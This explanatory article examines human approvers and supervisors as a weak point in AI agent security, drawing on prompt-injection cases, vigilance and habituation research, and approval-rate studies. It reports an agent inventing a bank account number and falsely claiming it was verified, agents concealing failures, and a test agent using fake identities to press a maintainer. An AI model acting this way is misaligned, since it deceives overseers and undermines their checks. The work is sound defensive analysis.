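# People as a security weakness in AI agent deployments: approval, supervision and social engineering

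## The people around an AI agent and how an attack can reach them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a reader to act on, an agent can send a message, change a file or pay a bill itself. Some of those actions cost money or are hard to undo, so companies that deploy agents usually have people approve certain actions beforehand, watch the agent at work or check its output. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed what the makers of 21 agent products had published about them by April 2026. All 21 relied on people for some part of their security, and 15 had a person approve individual actions while the agent was running.

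These people protect the deployment, but attackers can also target them. An attacker can gain by deceiving anyone whose approval releases a payment, and hardly needs to deceive someone who is too busy to read the request.

### From tool call to approval request

The model inside an agent only produces output and cannot access a file or a bank account by itself. When a task requires an action, the model produces a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a "send email" call includes a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step.

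An approval request is a message from the agent's software that lets a person allow or refuse a tool call before the tool runs. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications show the call's inputs first, so that the user can spot data that is about to leak, whether by accident or malice. Neither is required, so whoever builds the application decides whether a request appears and what it contains.

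Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, gives an example of an approval request. The request shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the literal command (`npm test`) and four possible answers. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that form, switch to a mode in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the user's place, or say no. The second answer creates a standing rule, which decides permission in advance for a whole class of actions. Many tool calls never produce a request, because Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking.

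The surrounding software enforces these rules, not the model. Text in the model's instructions can change what the agent attempts but not what the software allows. So an attacker who has fooled the model still has to get past the rules or the person who answers.

### A small company with an agent

An invented company of twelve people uses an agent that reads the shared inbox, edits files in the shared folder (including the supplier list and the invoice register) and prepares payments at the bank. The owner set it up, and the office manager answers its approval requests between her other tasks. The software requires her approval to send a payment or to email anyone outside the company, but not to edit files.

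This division is common. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says the company often has its agents ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase.

### What an attacker has to work with

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The company's inbox is one such point, since anyone can write to it. The office manager is another, because her answer decides what the agent's software does next.

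Social engineering means getting a person to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them. The definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry mostly concern tricking people into giving away access or information, such as a password. A broader ISO definition, reproduced in SNIA's *social engineering* entry, also covers manipulating people into performing actions. The ISO definition fits approvers better, because an office manager who clicks "yes" on a fraudulent payment hasn't revealed any information.

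Prompt injection is the counterpart aimed at the agent. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The trick can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing built in to separate commands from data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

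One rule he recommends comes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing, for as long as it is processing that text. A stranger who emails the company cannot make payments from its account, so an agent reading that stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The company in the example doesn't follow this rule, and following it would be awkward because the agent's whole purpose is to turn emailed invoices into payments. Whether a stranger's text leads to a payment therefore depends on the office manager's answer.

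OpenAI warns that a broad instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to mislead an agent, even one that asks for permission before taking sensitive actions.

Attacks on agents and attacks on people have also become more alike. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective injections now resemble social engineering more than blunt commands. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 was written as a friendly follow-up about restructuring materials. It worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker acts for an employer but hears all day from outsiders, some of whom lie, so the employer caps the refunds. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack by misleading the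 agent so that its approval request misleads the person reviewing it.

### Four positions a person can hold

An approver answers an agent's approval requests. She can permit whatever the pending action would do, and she sees the request and anything else she chooses to open. An attacker who misleads her gets the action carried out with an authorised person's consent. The attacker gains more if she carelessly chooses "don't ask again", because that also covers later actions she will never see. In Claude Code, a saved rule like this for a command still applies in future sessions on the same code repository.

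The supervisor watches the agent while it works and can stop or correct it, but its actions go ahead unless he intervenes. He sees a running stream of plans, tool calls and results, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as dense, rapidly generated and scattered across components. If the stream looks normal to him during an attack, the attacker gains time, and a few seconds may be enough for the agent to send an email or delete data.

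A reviewer checks finished work, such as a code change, and decides whether it goes into use. The reviewer sees the result, perhaps with the agent's own summary, but often little of how the agent produced it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. An attacker who gets past a reviewer makes a lasting change, such as a malicious line of code in a product or a false account number in a supplier list, and everyone afterwards assumes it has been checked.

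Outside people are those who did not deploy the agent but whom it contacts or affects. They control their own money, data and systems, and have no part in the deployer's permission settings. They may not know that an agent wrote the message they see. Misleading them yields money, data or access that the deployer could never have granted. An outside person can also be a reviewer. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test agent that used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused.

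In a small company one person holds several positions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agent products do this to users generally, since the person who wants the task done is also the one who must oversee it. In the example, authority falls out like this:

| Person | Position | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Approver; supervisor when she has the agent's activity on screen | Releases payments and outgoing emails, creates standing rules, stops the agent |
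| Bookkeeper, in once a month | Reviewer | Accepts or corrects the invoice register and supplier list; can query a payment after the money has gone |
| Owner | None of the four on a normal day | Chooses the agent's tools and permissions, sets the bank limit, can overrule the office manager |
| Accounts clerk at a supplier | Outside person | Issues invoices, confirms or changes the supplier's bank details |
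| Customer | Outside person | Pays the company, supplies personal data when an email asks for it |

The owner belongs on the list even though he answers no requests. Someone could talk him into widening the agent's permissions, and an email that appears to come from him is likely to influence the office manager.

### Three failures that look the same on the screen

Suppose the office manager receives a request to pay Northgate Supplies £4,180 for invoice 2291. The request includes an account number and a note that the details match the supplier list. She approves it, and the money goes to the wrong account. This could have happened in at least three ways.

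The agent may have made a mistake and taken the account number from the next row of the list. In that case, she missed an accidental error, and nobody lied to her. Wang and colleagues list hallucination (false but plausible model output) and misconfiguration alongside prompt injection as things that can misdirect an agent's actions.

Alternatively, an attacker emailed a forged invoice and a notice that Northgate had changed banks. The agent updated the list and prepared the payment, and its request repeats what was in the emails. The attacker has misled the office manager through the agent. If the request adds a confident explanation, the attack fits what *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) calls human-agent trust exploitation.

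In the last version there is no attacker, and the agent itself misleads the office manager. It found no account number for Northgate, so it filled in one that looked right and reported that it matched the supplier list, though it had never checked. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose stated reasoning does not reflect what drove their actions, and on agents whose reports conceal failures. The office manager doesn't need to settle whether such an agent intends anything, because its note is false either way.

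She sees the same request each time. If she only checks that the request looks plausible, all three payments go out. To stop them, she would need to compare the account number with a record that neither the sender of an email nor the agent could have altered, such as a signed contract, or call the supplier on a number she already had. The supplier list won't work for this check because the agent can edit it.

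It is still useful to distinguish the three errors, because they differ in how they can be caught and prevented. Checking the number against the supplier list would catch the mix-up of rows and the false report, since the list still holds the right number or none. It would miss the forged invoice, because the attacker's text had changed the list as well. An approver's good record of catching accidental errors is therefore weak evidence that they would catch fraud. Cleaner data helps prevent row mix-ups but not forged invoices, which require the company to limit what a stranger's email can trigger. To catch false reports, the approver needs evidence that does not come from the agent.

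### What greater autonomy leaves for the person to do

How much of this falls on the office manager depends on how the owner has set up the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's capability, so developers can make a strong model ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. It also separates autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The company's agent gained agency when the owner connected it to the bank.

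Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels and name each after the user's role. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these levels, traces such scales back to an old ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The five levels apply to the company's invoices roughly as follows.

As an operator, the office manager does the work and calls on the agent for help. It might summarise an invoice she has opened or suggest an entry, but it takes no action until she agrees. As a collaborator, she plans with the agent and divides the tasks with it, and she can take over its share at any point. As a consultant, she lets the agent lead the planning and the work, and it consults her for knowledge and preferences, such as which supplier can wait a week. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to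 take over directly. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action. As an observer, she has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

People answer approval requests at the lower levels too, but by the fourth level these requests are nearly all the contact they have with the agent, and they reach someone who has not followed the work. An approver may first learn that the invoice exists from the request, whereas an operator has already opened it. Mitchell and colleagues object that formal accounts of the user's changing role overlook the mental load of each change. To approve well, a person would have to judge each decision as an expert in the task, foresee unintended results and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions.

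Feng and colleagues raise part of this difficulty when they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions about approvers and ask whether an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit a disengaged approver. They also observe that if an agent at the fourth level needs only a simple approval to do what a fully autonomous agent does alone, the two pose similar risks. So an owner can learn little about security from the level without knowing the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a person stops out of those that reach them.

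A related distinction, which doesn't correspond to the levels, is whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop must decide before each action goes ahead, while a person on the loop watches the actions as they happen and can intervene. Mitchell and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" more widely, for anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. While the office manager is at lunch, a payment waits for her approval, but an edit to the supplier list goes ahead. She is in the loop for payments and outgoing emails. For file edits she is on the loop at best, and only while she has the agent's activity open on her screen.

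## Why people stop examining repeated requests

The office manager must approve every payment, but this protects the company only if she examines each request before she answers. Psychologists have studied people in comparable jobs since the Second World War, including radar operators, baggage screeners and pilots. They found several ways a competent and willing person stops noticing what she is there to notice. These have different triggers, and rest cures only some of them, though people tend to call them all fatigue.

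### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that repeats without consequence. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of the signal when it first appears and compares later appearances with that model. If they match, the response weakens. The comparison is unconscious, so people may not notice that they are looking less closely.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that visual processing dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

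Several of the same researchers then studied habituation over a working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 20 warnings that came up four times a day and never changed. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as warnings recurred within a session. Over the week, the average number of times the eyes came to rest on a warning fell from 9.1 to 7.35. The researchers compared the repeated images with new ones to separate habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline.

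The team also ran a field experiment, because a brain scan doesn't show whether anyone presses the wrong button. For three weeks, 102 students used a purpose-built Android app store and installed three apps each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the app's requested permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and they knew they could lose course credit for choosing too many dangerous apps. They saw fewer than five lists a day on average. At the start, they turned down 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission, which is in effect their catch rate. By the end, the rate was 55% among students whose warning always had the same design, although the task had not become any harder.

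In the team's statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. The odds started at roughly eight to one and fell to about 1.2 to one, a 54% chance of refusal, after 71 warnings, the number an average student saw in three weeks.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that people who are used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, possibly even when they can consciously tell the two apart. The office manager's calendar reminders could therefore dull her response to the agent's requests before the agent has sent any.

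### Loss of vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. During the Second World War, trained and motivated British radar operators were missing German submarines, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and reported each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps. Some people watched for two hours without a break, while others had a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions.

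Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more gradually after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later studies found that at least half of the eventual loss comes within the first 15 minutes. In Mackworth's test, a break after 30 minutes fully restored performance, and a telephone message encouraging people to try harder sharply improved it. But telling people beforehand to expect more signals during a supposed danger period had no effect. Telling an AI agent's supervisor how much is at stake may not help either.

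Researchers still disagree about what declines. They mostly frame the question in terms of signal detection theory, which assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. Real signals give more evidence on average than harmless events, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart they are:

d′ = (average evidence from signals − average evidence from harmless events) ÷ standard deviation

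An observer's criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she reports a signal. She will miss more signals if her sensitivity falls, because signals and harmless events then look more alike to her, or if she raises her criterion and reports only the obvious cases. False alarms help distinguish these explanations, because a higher criterion reduces both false alarms and correct detections.

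*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, traces the disagreement to two studies from 1963, one of which attributed the decrement to the criterion and the other to sensitivity. It adds a third possible explanation, that the observer stops attending to the display for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies point more consistently to a raised criterion and to such lapses than to lost sensitivity. If so, a supervisor could let an attack pass even when the evidence is in plain view and they are able to recognise it.

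The National Academies report that people also detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. This applies most directly to someone watching an agent's stream of activity. An approver who answers a few requests a day, rather than keeping a two-hour watch, is more affected by the rarity of harmful requests.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

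People also decided more quickly that an image was empty when tools were rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the common interpretation that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner. An office manager who has seen several hundred correct payments might likewise look at the name and the amount and stop before checking the account number.

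Some of these misses occur because a person who gives the same answer almost every time will sometimes give it by reflex. People catch many such errors when experimenters let them correct their last answer. This has helped less in harder searches, including one that Wolfe's group ran with X-ray images of luggage. An "undo" button would help an approver who clicked too fast, but not one who never saw the problem.

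How likely people are to miss a target depends on how rare that particular kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but the rate was 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An approver who catches mistyped amounts every week could therefore still miss a rare forged change of bank details.

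### Complacency and automation bias

People in these experiments had to find the target themselves, whereas the office manager has an agent that has already checked the invoice, or at least reports that it has. This introduces two further tendencies. Automation complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, usually after it has worked well for some time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of checking it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to cases where the system fails to give expected advice, and bias to cases where its advice is wrong.

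Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the best-known demonstration, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges missed very few failures.

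The standard experiment on automation bias, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), also used a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to mention, while those without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, people usually did it, even though other instruments that they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

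Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The company's agent resembles the automation with constant reliability because it has prepared hundreds of payments correctly. The office manager also has other duties competing for her attention. The agent's note that the account details match the supplier list is the kind of advice that people accept.

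### Browser warnings and phone permissions

Web browsers and phones have been interrupting people with security questions for far longer than agents have. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox to measure how often people clicked through to a page despite the warning. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, which were lower rates than many security specialists expected.

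The browsers differed much more on SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a site's identity or the security of the connection. Firefox users clicked through 33% of these and Chrome users 70.2%. Firefox required more clicks to continue, and by default it remembered a user's exception for a site, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings than Chrome users did. The two browsers also had different users, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of design alone. In a follow-up experiment in 2014, Felt and other researchers showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. Click-through fell from about 68% to 56%, which leaves much of the gap to other causes.

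Phone permission requests were less effective when Felt and colleagues (2012) studied them in *Android Permissions*. At the time, Android showed a list of permissions before each installation, and the user could accept them all or do without the app. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of the laboratory participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that the lists existed. Of the people surveyed, 3% answered all three comprehension questions correctly. So even if users had read the list, most would have misunderstood some of it.

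### Tired attention or sensible neglect

All of this suggests that attention wears out. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a different explanation in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do.

By Herley's arithmetic, if an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours recovering, the average user loses a tenth of an hour a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley made the same point about SSL warnings. Practically all of them were false alarms, so users who learned to dismiss them were almost always right to do so.

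The same reasoning applies to the office manager. Suppose that ringing a supplier takes three minutes, that her time costs £18 an hour, and that the call would expose a fraud four times in five. The call then costs 90p, so it is worth making for a £4,180 payment if more than about one such payment in 3,700 is fraudulent. For an outgoing email that could do £20 of damage, a three-minute check is worthwhile only if more than about one email in 18 is harmful. It would then be reasonable for her to skip the check on most emails, but not on payments. However, the stolen money would be the company's and the checks take up her own time, so her calculation may differ from the owner's.

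The evidence doesn't consistently favour one account. People clicked through SSL warnings more often than malware warnings, which fits Herley's account because SSL warnings were false much more often. The field experiment by Vance and colleagues partly fits it too. Students who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that refusing was not worth the trouble. But a second group saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, and by the end these students were still turning down 76% of the forbidden apps, compared with 55% in the group with the fixed design. Habituation can explain this 21-point gap, but incentives cannot, because they were the same for both groups.

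Research on vigilance also brings the two accounts closer together. The National Academies suggest that observers may require stronger evidence before reporting a signal because they have formed a more rational expectation of how rare signals are. An apparent decline in attention would then partly reflect a correct estimate of the odds. But that estimate is based on ordinary days and does not hold when someone is attacking the company.

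What an owner should do depends on why approvers stop examining requests. If they are tired, the owner should give them breaks, share the work among several people and send fewer requests of any kind. If they are making a rational choice because checking rarely seems worth the effort, rest will change little, and the owner needs to send a higher proportion of requests worth reading or make checking easier.

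Suppose the office manager gets 100 requests a month, one of them harmful. Dropping half of them at random would lighten her load, but the harmful share would stay at 1% and the harmful action would go through unseen half the time. Dropping 90 harmless requests would also lighten her load, and it would raise the harmful share to 10%. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, going from 1% to 10% cut misses from 30% to 16%. Both accounts favour dropping harmless requests, provided the owner can tell in advance which ones are harmless.

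Another way to raise the share is to plant fake threats, as airports do when their X-ray machines project images of weapons into real bags. Planting also adds work, so it should help under one account and hurt under the other. Vigilance studies offer some support for planting, because people who train with frequent signals keep detecting more of them when signals become rare. But recent experiments with simple letter displays suggest that planted targets mainly help people find targets of the same kind, so planting wrong amounts might do little to help people detect forged bank details.

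### Asking until the person gives in

Attackers already exploit repeated requests. Many companies protect logins with a notification on the employee's phone, so a stolen password is useless unless the employee taps "accept". An attacker who has the password can keep trying to log in, and each attempt sends another notification.

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems after a contractor received repeated login requests, refused them at first and eventually accepted one. According to Uber's *Security update*, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's device. In messages that journalists and security researchers published, the attacker also claimed to have contacted the contractor while posing as Uber's IT staff. After logging in, the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in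 internal tools, including Slack. The attacker posted a message to a company-wide channel and downloaded internal messages, as well as information from a tool the finance team used for invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases holding customers' sensitive information.

The contractor refused several of the notifications, so inattention doesn't fully explain why he accepted one. Accepting was also the quickest way to make them stop. An agent that retries after a refusal could put an approver in the same position, whether an attacker has misled it or it is trying to finish its task. If an approver refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and each answer is independent of the last, she has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of approving at least one of 20 attempts. Real answers aren't independent, because repetition might alert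 her or wear her down. Either way, a high refusal rate for single harmful requests offers little protection if the software allows unlimited retries.

### How far this applies to agents

None of the classic experiments involved AI agents, whose requests vary more than the older warnings did. One request might concern a payment to a printer and the next an email to a customer. This variety could slow habituation, but it may not help much. In the app-store experiment, the listed permissions also changed from app to app, and the catch rate still fell when the design stayed the same. Variety also makes requests harder to judge, because nobody can give the office manager a complete list of harmful requests like the four forbidden permissions the students had to remember.

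Agent requests also interrupt work that the person wants finished, whereas Mackworth's observers had nothing to gain from missing a skip. Browser warnings interrupted work too, but refusing one usually meant losing a single page. Refusing an agent can stall a job that has been running for an hour, so the pressure to approve is probably stronger.

Requests are also seldom wrong in practice. More than a third of the warnings in the app-store experiment included a forbidden permission, and even the rarest targets in the 2005 search experiment appeared in one image out of a hundred. If the office manager approves 20 payments a week and one a year is fraudulent, the rate is about one in a thousand. At rates in that range, the game's players found 27% of the items. Unlike the players, she knows the suppliers and can take as long as she likes, so 27% isn't a forecast for her.

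But she gets very little feedback, and feedback was one of the few things that reliably helped in Mackworth's experiments. A fraudulent payment looks like any other once it has gone through. The bookkeeper might find the wrong account number a month later, and by then the office manager will have approved about 80 more payments.

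## Estimating what an approval step catches

An owner who wants to know how many harmful actions get past the office manager needs her catch rate, the share of harmful actions she blocks. The approval software can't supply it because it records whether she clicked "yes" or "no", but not whether she was right. Most published figures from real use are therefore approval rates, which give the share of requests that people allow.

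### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the best-known figure, that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this figure comes from telemetry, the usage data that the program sends back to the company. At launch, Claude Code could read files without approval but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network.

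The 93% approval rate covers only requests that people saw, so it leaves out every action that ran without a request. A request to run some tests counts as much as a request to delete a folder, and the figure doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a higher approval rate of 97%, but also that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Someone who always works in that mode has stopped checking individual actions, but has no effect on the approval rate.

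People also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed usage data from Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

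Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to supervising the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading of the same numbers, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

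Why people interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

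The experienced group is also unusual. The figures on automatic approval cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

### What developers report about their own approvals

Usage data can't show how closely anyone read a request. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

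Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Each group had only about 100 people, so the six-point gap could easily be chance, and it is little evidence that people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions carefully.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more loosely. Careless approval may also lead to incidents that people then know about. Either way, the result gives an owner little reason to expect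 that telling approvers about past incidents will make them careful.

These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't random. The researchers recruited through social media, mostly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 because people had finished too quickly. Respondents may also misremember their habits or describe them too favorably. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. The 64% is a share of people, so readers can't use it to work out what share of harmful requests get through.

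### Counting the harmful actions that pass

The number an owner needs comes from a short formula:

harmful actions that pass = requests × harmful share × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the company in the example gives its agent much more work, and the office manager now answers 100 requests a day on 250 working days, or 25,000 requests a year. If 1 in 500 is harmful, she receives 50 harmful requests a year. If she catches 60% of them, she stops 30 and lets 20 through.

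The 1 in 500 is an assumption, and an owner would have to replace it with an estimate for their own deployment. The 60% is close to the result for participants who approved each action separately in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). However, 7 of the 18 actions in that experiment were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the user had given.

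Other studies found lower catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional request with only a short description of the action stopped 45% of the harmful actions. At that rate, 27 or 28 of the office manager's 50 harmful requests would pass.

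Anthropic's result was much worse. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. At that rate, 43 of the 50 would pass. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving, which may have lowered the refusal rate. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the result while promoting an automated reviewer as the alternative to manual approval.

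These studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. But harmful requests were common in the experiments with higher catch rates, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. This is what research on rare targets would predict. If harmful requests are as rare as 1 in 500, a 60% catch rate is probably optimistic for an approver who gets no special help.

A single catch rate can hide a weakness that matters more than the average. Suppose that 45 of the 50 harmful requests are accidents, such as mistyped amounts, and the other five are frauds. The office manager catches 65% of the accidents and 15% of the frauds. On average, she stops 29.25 accidents and 0.75 frauds, for an overall catch rate of 60%, but lets through more than four of the five frauds. Where possible, an owner should work out the formula separately for each kind of harm and multiply each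 result by that harm's typical cost, because one diverted payment could cost more than twenty clumsy emails.

### Why the approval rate hides the catch rate

The office manager's software reports that she approved 93% of the 25,000 requests, which means she refused 1,750. In the example, 30 of those refusals stopped something harmful, and the other 1,720 concerned harmless requests. If she had refused the same 1,720 but caught none of the harmful ones, her approval rate would have been almost the same:

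| Harmful requests caught, out of 50 | Catch rate | All refusals | Approval rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1,720 | 93.12% |
| 30 | 60% | 1,750 | 93.00% |
| 50 | 100% | 1,770 | 92.92% |

The reason is easier to see in general terms. Let *h* be the harmful share of requests, *c* the catch rate, and *a* the share of harmless requests that the person approves. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × (1 − *c*)

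Raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% lowers the approval rate by *h*, which is 0.2 percentage points here. Ordinary variation would obscure most of that change. If each answer were an independent draw with a 7% chance of refusal, the yearly number of refusals would have a standard deviation of about 40, while catching 30 harmful requests instead of none would add only 30 refusals.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers given the conventional request approved 91.7% of the harmless actions and 55% of the harmful ones. If they kept to those rates when only 1 request in 500 was harmful, they would approve 91.6% of all requests. That is close to the figure for Claude Code, even though they would miss more than half of the harmful actions.

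An approval rate limits the catch rate when harmful requests are common. If half of all requests were harmful and a reviewer approved 93% of everything, she could have caught at most 14% of the harmful ones, because she refused only 7% of requests. A reviewer who approves every request catches nothing, however common harm is. But when harmful requests are rare, an approval rate in the low nineties is compatible with any catch rate.

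Refusals aren't good evidence of vigilance either. Fewer than 2% of the office manager's refusals stopped anything harmful, and the rest may have been ordinary direction, such as wanting to pay a supplier next week instead or disliking the wording of an email. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers cited misunderstanding or a wrong direction as a reason for intervening in an agent's work, while 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

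### An attacker who can try again

The calculation so far treats harmful requests as if they arrived at a steady rate, like typing errors, but a deliberate attacker can keep trying, as the one at Uber did. If the office manager catches 60% of a certain kind of fraud, three attempts carry no penalty and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or about 78%

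Repeated attempts on the same approver may not be independent, because earlier attempts can alert her or wear her down, or because she follows a fixed habit. Suppose 60% of approvers ring the supplier about every change of bank details and 40% never do. The catch rate across all approvers is 60%, but an attacker who keeps trying the same person still has only a 40% chance of succeeding, because she either always checks or never does.

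An attacker who can approach several approvers gets round this because he needs only one who doesn't ring. He may also learn from refusals. If his first invoice was refused because the amount was unusual, he can ask for the usual amount in the next one, and the office manager's chance of catching it falls below 60%.

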